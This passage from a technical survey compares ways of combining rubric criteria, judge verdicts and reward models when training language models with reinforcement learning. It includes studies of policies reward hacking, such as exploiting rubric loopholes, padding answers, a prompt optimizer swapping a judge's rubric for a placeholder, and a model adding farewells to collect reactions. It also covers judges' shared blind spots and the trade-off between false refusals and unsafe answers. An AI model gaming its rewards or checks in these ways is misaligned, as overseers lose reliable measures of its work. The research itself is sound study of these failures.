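The next table gives the results for the medical version of Qwen3-4B. Those for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
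| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, so length, the most obvious explanation, probably didn't cause the drop. Changing the weights didn't help either. A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most learning. Replacing the judge that scored the finished models with one from another family barely changed the ranking.

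Changing how the criteria combine did help. Grouping them without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. On Qwen3-8B, ProRubric reached 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the sum.

Graded credit within each group did about as well as pass or fail, and so did a single holistic score, for which the judge reads the whole list of criteria and gives one overall grade. The differences among these variants are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the results don't show that a strict AND is the best rule. In all the variants, no criterion earns a fixed reward of its own, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes only this weaker claim.

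Every one of these rewards also left the model's answers less appropriate than before training. ProRubric mostly slowed the decline. In separate runs that tracked progress during training, appropriateness under the sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. The model scored higher before training partly because it gave conservative answers that missed most of the detailed requirements. A developer might therefore accept some loss of appropriateness for better coverage, though probably not this much.

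Ordinary imitation did better than any of the rewards on this measure. Training the 4B model to copy example answers released with the rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But accuracy on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5 per cent, and the 8B model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by 12 points. Still, a developer who already has good example answers has reason to try imitation before designing a better rubric reward.

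The damage also depended on the subject. Under the sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, naming a concept earned no reward because the criteria required derivations, but the rubric still rewarded correct material that nobody had requested. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where breadth is part of the aim, the sum scored higher than ProRubric at both model sizes.

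### Vetoes and masks

A veto is less strict than requiring every criterion to hold, because only designated criteria can cancel the reward. The others can stay in a weighted sum and still give the policy a detailed signal.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a method from Huawei for models that answer questions about images, divides criteria into essential and additional ones and multiplies the weighted sum by two masks:

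$$R = m_{\text{format}} \; m_{\text{content}} \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k$$

The content mask applies the rule from the first section, which sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or partly meets two. A score below 0.5 counts as a failure, and a score of at least 0.5 but below 1 counts as a partial pass. The format mask is 0 if the response gets stuck in a loop or mixes languages. Additional criteria can raise a response's score only if it passes.

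The method computes the scores $\tilde s_k$ by stretching the judge's raw scores for each criterion within the group, so that small differences between responses become visible. Combined with the mask, this can give zero reward to a response the judge scored highly. Suppose the group's raw scores on each of two essential criteria range from 0.9 to 1.0. The stretching moves 0.9 down to 0.5, so a response with 0.9 on both now has two partial passes and gets zero. If every response had scored 0.9 on both, the stretching would have moved them all up to 1, and all would have passed. Whether a response passes the mask therefore depends partly on the other responses in the group, not just on the rubric.

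The method raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on 15 visual benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points more than ordinary training on verifiable answers, depending on the dataset. The rubric, the checking procedure and the score stretching changed along with the mask, so this comparison can't show how much the mask contributed.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), which also trains models on images, gives zero reward to any response with a confirmed pitfall, meaning a listed mistake. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted average of a pass/fail mark for the final answer and partial credit for the positive criteria. A correct answer therefore loses its whole reward if the judge wrongly confirms a pitfall.

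A narrower veto applies to only one part of the reward. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train agents that use software tools and score them on tool choice, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness. Breaking a strict rule gives the affected dimension a penalty score, but the reward is still a weighted sum of all four scores. If the penalty is −1, the lowest ordinary score, and the weights are equal, an agent that breaks a strict rule in one dimension and is perfect in the others scores 0.5. An agent that breaks no strict rule but meets only three quarters of the criteria in every dimension gets the same score.

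*RUBAS* adds rubric scores, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, yet it outperformed a stricter baseline that multiplies pass/fail conditions. Under that baseline, an agent given a harmful request earns a reward only if it finishes, refuses and calls no tool. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score across four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 24.2 per cent with the baseline and to 15.9 per cent with the rubric, with similar ability to use tools. On Qwen3-14B the gap was much smaller, with scores of 26.4 per cent for the baseline and 24.8 per cent for the rubric. The rubric also checks far more than the baseline does, so its advantage may come from the extra detail rather than from adding scores instead of multiplying them.

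*CARE* provides the clearest test of a veto. Its veto criteria target loopholes that appear during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a good reference answer from GPT-4.1 and decides whether the policy has exploited a criterion. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, and a response that fails it loses the whole reward.

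Two runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Base used this procedure to find loopholes and differed in whether a violation cancelled the reward or only lowered an average. The table compares them with training on the original rubric and with a run that kept the veto but removed the reference answers.

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
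| New criteria, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| New criteria, veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| New criteria, veto, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto outperformed averaging on all three benchmarks, though by modest margins. With ten criteria, a response that exploits a loophole but meets the other nine still scores 0.9 under averaging, so averaging does little to discourage the exploit.

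The last row shows the risk of using a veto when the judge has no reference answer. The judge's decisions about loopholes matched human reviewers' only 67.1 per cent of the time, down from 99.1 per cent, and two of the three scores fell below those for the original rubric. A good response loses its whole reward to a mistaken veto, rather than the few points it would lose to a mistaken criterion in a sum. *CARE* also cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier rubric method in which a veto proved effective.

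### A faulty sum or missing criteria?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) reported the same reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a few months before *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but explained it differently. They attributed it to rubrics listing what a response should contain but leaving out most of what it should avoid.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a summed reward, using rubrics from RubricHub, the collection also used for the medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. For the run in which a strong judge provided the reward, three frontier models compared the medical answers from before and after training. The frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they graded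 without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

About 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Under 9 per cent went to criteria that check whether a claim is true or forbid something. Training raised satisfaction of the first kind from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent and slightly lowered satisfaction of the second kind. No way of combining verdicts can fully repair such a rubric, because if nothing in it forbids padding or false claims, a padded answer with a few errors can pass even when every criterion is required.

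Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, since they didn't change the rubrics and train again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did retrain after changing only how the criteria were grouped, and appropriateness rose, so summing the criteria causes some of the damage. But two thirds of the loss remained. The paper attributes this remainder to ProRubric still adding up its groups, which lets extra material raise the reward. That explanation is weak, because the variant with a single group has nothing to add up and lost just as much appropriateness. It also learned from fewer prompts, because about two thirds of its GRPO groups had identical rewards, which should have kept it closer to the untrained model.

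Missing criteria could account for much of what remains, but there is little direct evidence. Failure clauses add prohibitions that the original rubrics lack, but in medicine they contributed only 2.3 points, less than the variation between ProRubric's training runs. In science, regrouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so wording clearly mattered there. A better test would keep the summed reward and add criteria against padding and false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues list this experiment as a next step.

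Judges' errors can make a conjunctive reward too lenient or too strict. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion that all three frontier models rejected. The most common error, at 32.9 per cent, was to pass a criterion that required two things when the response had only one. ProRubric asks its judge for this kind of combined verdict, so it may reward responses that meet only some of the criteria. Checking each criterion separately and multiplying the verdicts can instead reject responses that meet them all. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of satisfied criteria and its errors are independent, a response that meets all ten criteria passes only about 60 per cent of the time.

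### Modelling which criteria depend on which

A conjunction treats every criterion in a group as a condition for all the others, though many real dependencies run one way. Credit for using evidence well makes little sense if the facts are wrong, but correct facts are worth something even without evidence. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, build these relations into the reward. For each rubric, their method, GEAR, draws a graph of prerequisites and of conditions that make a criterion applicable, such as a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer that applies only when the response gives medical advice. It then discounts each criterion according to how well the response meets the ones it depends on:

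$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

The judge's score for criterion $i$ is $p_i$, and $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria it depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition of applicability. The final reward is a weighted sum of the discounted scores $\hat q_i$ instead of the raw scores. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for use of evidence and 0.3 for factual grounding, which is a strong prerequisite for it. Use of evidence then counts as 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40. A plain weighted sum would count it as 0.9, and a hard gate with a cutoff of 0.5 would count it as 0.

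The table shows average scores on three benchmarks of medical dialogue, writing and legal reasoning. All the runs used the same rubrics and judges.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates were meant to improve on the sum but did worse. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy judgements, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. Where human annotators agreed that the dependency held, the gates kept only 23 per cent of the credit that responses deserved, while GEAR kept 65 per cent. In the medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by contrast, grouping the criteria slightly raised coverage. One possible reason is that ProRubric's judge reads a whole group at once, so errors on separate criteria have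 less chance to multiply.

Lv and colleagues acknowledge that GEAR can't supply a criterion that the rubric omits, but one of their controls is relevant to the dispute about missing criteria. They wrote the dependencies into the text of each criterion and went back to a plain sum. Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, more than halfway to GEAR's 73.3. A criterion that now reads "uses evidence, and the facts are right" is itself a conjunction, so better wording and better aggregation partly fix the same problem.

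The benchmark scores come from detailed rubrics, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that kind of score rose while the answers got worse. It is somewhat reassuring that blinded human reviewers preferred GEAR's responses to the plain sum's in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties, but they did not compare either set with the untrained model's responses.

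## Judges used as hard constraints

The vetoes in the last section cancelled a rubric score. Xu and colleagues at Meta developed Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which applies vetoes to the score from an ordinary reward model. Reward models give high scores to some wrong responses, so CGPO adds judges to catch them. The reward model's score counts only if a response passes every judge.

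Xu and colleagues give examples from their own reward model. A maths solution that ended in 15 scored 4.75, while one that reached the correct answer, −15, scored 4.59. A rule that compares final answers catches this error. Another task asked for a function that recognises perfect cubes. The reward model gave 1.8 to a hard-coded list of numbers and 0.96 to a short calculation, which Xu and colleagues label as the better answer. But the calculation takes a square root where it needs a cube root, so it rejects 27. A unit test would catch this mistake, which a reader can easily miss.

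### One training step

CGPO starts from a constrained problem:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big((x,y) \in \Sigma\big) \ge 1, \quad D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) \le KL_{\max}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\Sigma$ is the allowed region, the set of prompts and responses that satisfy every constraint. The policy should maximize the score without ever leaving that region or moving too far from its starting point. Each training step has four parts:

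1. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Every judge for the task checks every response. Some judges are rules and some are language models.
3. A response that fails any one judge counts as a violation.
4. An update rule makes high-scoring responses that passed more likely. Depending on the rule, it may also make violations less likely.

The text requires a response to pass every judge, but the printed algorithm joins the verdicts with a logical OR, which would let through a response that passed only one. There is no Lagrangian multiplier to adjust during training, so developers have fewer settings to tune.

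### The calibrated and constrained rewards

A reward model learns to rank responses to the same prompt, so its raw scores may not be comparable between prompts. CGPO therefore compares each response with a baseline response $\bar y$ to the same prompt:

$$R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big)$$

The baseline is either a good response from existing training data or one that the starting model wrote before this stage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result estimates the chance that people would prefer the response to the baseline. It always lies between 0 and 1, so one extreme raw score can't dominate an update. The judges then turn it into the constrained reward:

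$$R_{\text{cr}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) & \text{if } (x,y) \in \Sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This example uses four responses to one maths problem, with a baseline that scores 4.00. Responses A and B have the raw scores from Xu and colleagues' example, and the other scores are invented. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the four.

| Response | Raw score | Calibrated reward | Advantage without the judge | Constrained reward | Advantage with the judge |
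|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 4.75 | 0.68 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.26 |
| B: right | 4.59 | 0.64 | +0.08 | 0.64 | +0.39 |
| C: right, clumsily written | 3.50 | 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.38 | +0.12 |
| D: wrong | 4.20 | 0.55 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.26 |

Without the judge, training would favour the wrong answer A most and make the correct answer C less likely. With the judge, training makes both correct answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely. A reward of zero becomes a negative advantage only because the other responses raise the mean reward above zero.

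The constraint is also softer than the formal problem suggests, because training maximizes the average of $R_{\text{cr}}$. Suppose one style of answer earns a calibrated reward of 0.9 but passes the judges only 80 per cent of the time, while a more careful style earns 0.6 and always passes. The averages are 0.72 and 0.60, so training pushes the policy toward the riskier style. The policy can offset some violations with higher scores on the responses that pass, even though no single response can offset its own violation.

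### Three ways to treat a violation

Xu and colleagues built three update rules. Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG) works as shown in the table and lowers the probability of every response that violates a constraint. Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT) discards those responses and trains the policy to imitate the best one that remains.

Constrained Online Direct Preference Optimization (CODPO) builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. CODPO forms the pairs from fresh samples, matching a high-scoring response that passed with a low-scoring one that violated the constraint. In the example, it would pair B with D and leave out A, even though A is the wrong answer that the reward model scores highest. This may be one reason CODPO did worst of the three in several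 tests, though Xu and colleagues didn't examine this explanation.

### Why each task has its own judges

CGPO divides prompts into five tasks: general chat, instruction following, maths and coding, engagement (keeping users interested), and harmful requests. Each task has its own judges and optimizer settings. The first three share a reward model for helpfulness, and the other two each have their own. Xu and colleagues argue that no single weighting can suit every prompt, since 90 per cent helpfulness and 10 per cent harmlessness may suit ordinary requests but not dangerous ones.

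| Judge | Weakness it guards against | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | High scores for wrong solutions | A rule compares the final answer with the known one |
| Coding | High scores for code that doesn't work | The code has to pass unit tests |
| Precise instructions | Missed requirements, such as "answer in two paragraphs" | Rules cover more than 30 types of request |
| False refusal | High scores for refusing ordinary chat requests | A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model detects refusals |
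| Factuality | High scores for false claims | Llama 3 70B compares the response with a reference answer |
| Safety | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts that the safety reward model misses | Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, applies written guidelines |

Some of these judges work only because each task has its own set of judges. The false-refusal judge receives the response without the prompt, so it detects refusals whether or not they are justified. On harmful prompts, it would veto correct refusals. The factuality judge covers only trivia and science questions with a reference answer, so most open-ended chat gets no factual check.

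The language-model judges give verdicts without writing out their reasoning. CGPO compares the probabilities that a judge assigns to "pass" and "fail" and uses the more probable word as the verdict, so a 51 per cent probability of "fail" vetoes the response as completely as a 99 per cent probability. The rule-based judges make errors too. They reject a correct solution if its answer isn't in the expected format, but Xu and colleagues accept these false rejections because they also teach the policy to follow format instructions.

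### Results against PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues started with Llama 3 70B and, after supervised training, gave it a warm-up of 3,000 DPO steps, then ran PPO or CGPO for 600 steps. The DPO baseline continued to 14,000 steps. PPO used one reward model, trained on combined data from all tasks, and no judges. The table's figures are percentages, and higher is better except in the last two rows.

| Benchmark | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CODPO | CRRAFT |
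|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 18.1 | 43.2 |
| Arena-Hard (harder chat) | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 16.8 | 36.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 70 | 83 |
| MATH | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 47 |
| HumanEval (coding), no examples | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| MBPP (coding), no examples | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 51 | 57 |
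| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 55 | 58 |
| Unsafe responses | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| False refusals | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 12 |

The PPO model's coding performance collapsed when the prompt contained no worked examples, which Xu and colleagues describe as severe reward hacking. But with four examples in the prompt, the same model solved 66 per cent of HumanEval and 62 per cent of MBPP, about as well as the other models. It could evidently still program, so the collapse probably came mostly from how it presented its answers.

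A change in how the model presents its answers probably also explains much of CGPO's apparent gain. The warm-up model scored 15 per cent on HumanEval without examples and 70 per cent with them. CRPG raised the score without examples to 76 per cent, but the score with examples only to 71. A model that answers properly without examples is more useful, but the fivefold rise overstates how much its programming improved.

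The safety results fall short of a guarantee. CRPG cut false refusals to 4 per cent, but unsafe responses rose from 3 to 5 per cent. CODPO had the opposite result, with 1 per cent unsafe responses and 24 per cent false refusals. The three versions used the same judges, prompts and reward models, so the update rule strongly affected the balance between the two errors. The classifiers that measured these rates resembled the judges used in training, so they may miss some of the same errors.

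### How much the judges contribute

Xu and colleagues repeated the CRPG run without any judges. Coding scores without examples fell sharply after about 180 steps, much as they had under PPO. This is good evidence that the judges prevented the collapse. It also shows that separate reward models are not enough to prevent it, since this run still had them. Maths scores and coding scores with examples still rose, but by less than with the judges.

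The chat results are harder to attribute to the judges. CRRAFT beat CRPG by 17.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the same judges, so that gap comes from the update rule. CRPG beat PPO by only 1.1 points, and CODPO scored lower than PPO. The published comparison without judges covers only maths and coding, so it doesn't show how much the judges helped chat. Xu and colleagues also didn't remove the judges one at a time or add them to PPO, which would have separated the judges' effect from that of the calibrated reward and the task-specific settings.

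CRPG runs also did better when they started from the warm-up rather than the supervised model, on every tracked benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Starting from the fully trained DPO model gave higher scores at first but no better final results, and some scores fell late in training. PPO had the same warm-up, so the warm-up doesn't explain CGPO's lead over PPO.

CGPO needs more computation than simpler methods because it runs several reward models and judges, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

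### What the convergence theorem assumes

Xu and colleagues also state a theorem that CGPO converges under what they call a few mild assumptions. The theorem concerns the true allowed region $\Sigma$ and has no term for judges' errors, and their derivation treats every response that passes the judges as belonging to $\Sigma$. The guarantee therefore assumes, in effect, that the judges are always right. The appendices contain no proof that would show how much judge error the guarantee could tolerate.

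Random errors would do limited damage. If a judge passes a bad response 10 per cent of the time, a calibrated reward of 0.9 shrinks to an average of 0.09. Consistent errors are worse. If the judge always passes one kind of bad response, that kind earns the full 0.9, and training makes it more common. With imperfect judges, the most that CGPO can promise is a good policy within the region that the judges accept. ("How pass/fail checks are gamed" covers policies that find the difference.)

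### Later uses of the method

Meta's researchers have since reused parts of CGPO, though not always the vetoes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* trained Llama 3 70B with a variant of CGPO and the CRRAFT update rule. Each of the three training tasks had its own prompts and reward model, one for helpfulness, one for safety and one for predicting whether a user would leave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. In a live test, the version with the most weight on this prediction received 28 per cent more Love reactions than a version without it.

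The policy also learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave this reaction as they end a conversation. The researchers dealt with this by balancing the weights on the three tasks. None of the tasks, as defined, includes a judge for needless farewells. One would be easy to add once someone noticed the habit, but a set of judges, like a rubric, covers only the faults its designers thought of.

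*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used CGPO to train models to check and correct their own maths. One version dropped prompts for which no sampled response contained a correct solution or a correct check, and trained the policy to imitate the best responses to the remaining prompts. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A second version, whose update rule also used failed responses, scored 87.2 per cent. The second version also rewarded each solution and each check separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule, but the result is consistent with CRPG's lead over CRRAFT on maths and coding.

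A per-response veto can't express a limit on the policy's overall behaviour, such as "no more than half of the answers may be long". *Think Smarter not Harder* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds limits of this kind. In its example, a model writes two short and two long answers to an easy problem and to a hard one. All four answers to the easy problem are right. On the hard problem, both long answers are right but only one short answer is.

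CGPO's rule accepts one top-scoring answer per problem and breaks ties at random, so it may pick a long answer to the easy problem and a short one to the hard problem. Yu and colleagues instead score each type of answer by how much more accurate it is than the other. Long answers score 0 on the easy problem and 0.5 on the hard one, so the limited allowance of long answers goes to the hard problem. This method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH500 by 4.1 points while using 2.16 times as much computation per answer. That is about twice the gain from using the same amount of computation to sample several answers and take the most common one.

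### Rules that overrule a model judge

In CGPO, rules and language models have equal power, because either can veto a response. Some later systems let a rule limit what a language-model judge can award. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a guard of this kind for agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. If $J$ is the judge's score, the guarded score is

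$$R = \begin{cases} \min(J, 0.2) & \text{if the answer shares no words with the retrieved text} \\ J & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cap is meant to stop a judge from rewarding a fluent answer that is unrelated to the evidence. It limits the score to 0.2 when an answer shares no words with the documents, so an invented answer that the judge scores at 0.9 gets 0.2. Unlike a veto, the cap preserves differences among bad answers that score below 0.2. However, it is easy to avoid, because an invented answer that copies one word from the documents keeps its 0.9. It may also lower the score of a correct "yes" if that word doesn't appear in the documents.

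Lyngkhoi and colleagues recommend their language-model judge mainly for evaluation, because calling one for every training response is slow. In their main result, exact answers to questions about legal contracts rose from 60 to 69 per cent. This rise reflects the training as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the guard's own effect.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, uses rules to make the final decision in a system that improves prompts automatically. The system changes no model weights, but the problem is similar to the one in training because one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise a score that often comes from another. In an early version, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software filled in a default score of 3 out of 5. The average error against the reference scores fell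 from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system therefore selected the placeholder as the best rubric.

Wahi's later system applies a proposed edit only if

$$M \wedge T = 1$$

where $M$ is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check and $T$ is 1 if a language-model judge approves. The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still produces output in the right format. The system then reruns the tests and reverses the edit if the pass rate has fallen.

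Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals by these rules in about 50 rounds of optimization. Six were for falls in the pass rate. The count also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi says a person discovered it after the system had accepted it. For tasks with free-form answers, a language-model judge determines the pass rate, so a fixed rule for comparing pass rates is only as reliable as that judge.

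Adding a rule in this way can only make acceptance stricter, so it can block some of the judge's false accepts but can't repair a false reject. In one of Wahi's cases, an agent reviewing a contract flagged an illegal 36-month term, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead. Wahi lists this kind of error as having no mechanical remedy.

The judge therefore still needs improving, but Wahi found that rewriting its instructions did little. Four rounds of changes to a code-quality rubric lowered exact agreement with the reference scores from 46.3 to 42.6 per cent. Most of the reference scores came from a language model tuned on human scores. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score, with the same rubric, raised agreement to 51.9 per cent. CGPO's language-model judges give a verdict without reasoning, so they might benefit from the same change, though each response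 would take longer to check.

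## Voting rules for several judges and checks

Developers can also deal with an unreliable judge by using several judges to assess the same question, such as whether a solution is correct. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, and the developer needs a rule for settling the disagreement. In Meta's CGPO, by contrast, each judge checks a different requirement, so a single failure is enough to reject a response.

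### Seven rules

In the table, $s_j$ is judge $j$'s verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $r_j$ is its score on a numerical scale, $\bar r$ is the mean score and $K$ is the number of judges.

| Rule | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | $s_1 s_2 \cdots s_K$ | Every judge must pass the response |
| Majority | $\mathbf{1}[\sum_j s_j > K/2]$ | More than half must pass it |
| Any-pass | $\max_j s_j$ | One pass is enough |
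| Weighted vote | $\mathbf{1}[\sum_j w_j s_j \ge m]$ | Some judges count for more than others |
| Mean | $\bar r$ | The reward is the average score |
| Minimum | $\min_j r_j$ | The reward is the lowest score |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | $\bar r - \lambda \frac{1}{K} \sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2$ | The average score, less a multiple of the variance |

If three judges score a response at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.70, the minimum is 0.30, and the penalized mean with $\lambda = 1$ is 0.62. A response that all three score at 0.7 gets 0.70 under all three rules.

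### Three judges with independent errors

Suppose each of three judges passes 10 per cent of bad responses and fails 10 per cent of good ones, and their errors are independent. A unanimity rule passes a bad response with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. It passes a good response with probability 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, so it rejects 27.1 per cent of good ones. A majority rule passes 2.8 per cent of bad responses, because exactly two judges err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, and all three err with probability 0.1 per cent.

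The last two columns apply these rates to a hard task on which only 100 of 1,000 responses are good.

| Rule | False accepts | False rejects | Good responses passed (of 100) | Bad responses passed (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 27.1% | 73 | 1 |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 97 | 25 |
| Any-pass | 27.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 244 |
| Weights 2, 1, 1 with 3 needed | 1.9% | 10.9% | 89 | 17 |

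False accepts do the most harm in GRPO groups that contain no good response, because a single accepted response then gets a large positive advantage. In a group of eight bad responses, the chance of at least one false accept is 57 per cent with one judge, 20 per cent with a majority of three and 0.8 per cent with unanimity. But on hard prompts, where a group may contain only one good response, unanimity rejects that response more than a quarter of the time.

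Averaging the three verdicts makes the reward less noisy but doesn't reduce the average error. A bad response still receives 0.1 on average, as it would from one judge, but the standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

### When all three accept the same bad response

These gains depend on independence. Suppose all three judges accept any fluent maths solution whose only mistake is in the last sum. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives a real example with one judge, which accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. If 5 per cent of bad responses have this flaw, and each judge still passes 10 per cent of bad responses overall, the false accept rates become:

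| Rule | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Any-pass | 27.1% | 19.2% |

Unanimity now passes fifty times as many bad responses as before, and no voting rule can do better than 5 per cent, because the judges never disagree about the flawed solutions. As with consistent errors in CGPO's judges, training then makes the flawed solutions more common. If half of all bad responses had the flaw, unanimity would pass half of them. In Wang's runs, training raised single judges' false accept rates from between 16 and 56 per cent to between 47 and 99 per cent. ("How pass/fail checks are gamed" explains how a policy finds a blind spot.)

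### Early experiments with reward-model ensembles

Researchers first tested these rules on reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality and used its preferences to train much smaller ones. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

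They first used the ensembles for best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 samples per prompt. Compared with a single small reward model, the ensembles improved the true score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score still declined as n grew under the mean, but not under the minimum or the penalized mean. In PPO training, those two rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A KL penalty alone needed a weight of 0.2 to stop the decline, which noticeably lowered performance.

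With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent when it trained on the penalized mean. This suggests that the mean did worse because a policy can score well under it with a response that one model badly overrates.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model.

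| Ensemble of five | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Same pretraining | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |

A single reward model scored 85.3 per cent. The choice of members therefore mattered more than the choice of voting rule. Taking the minimum, which had worked well for Coste and colleagues, did slightly worse than taking the mean.

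No ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model on an ensemble, about 50 per cent of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. The reward models all favoured these features, so their scores did not reflect any uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, and that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction there.

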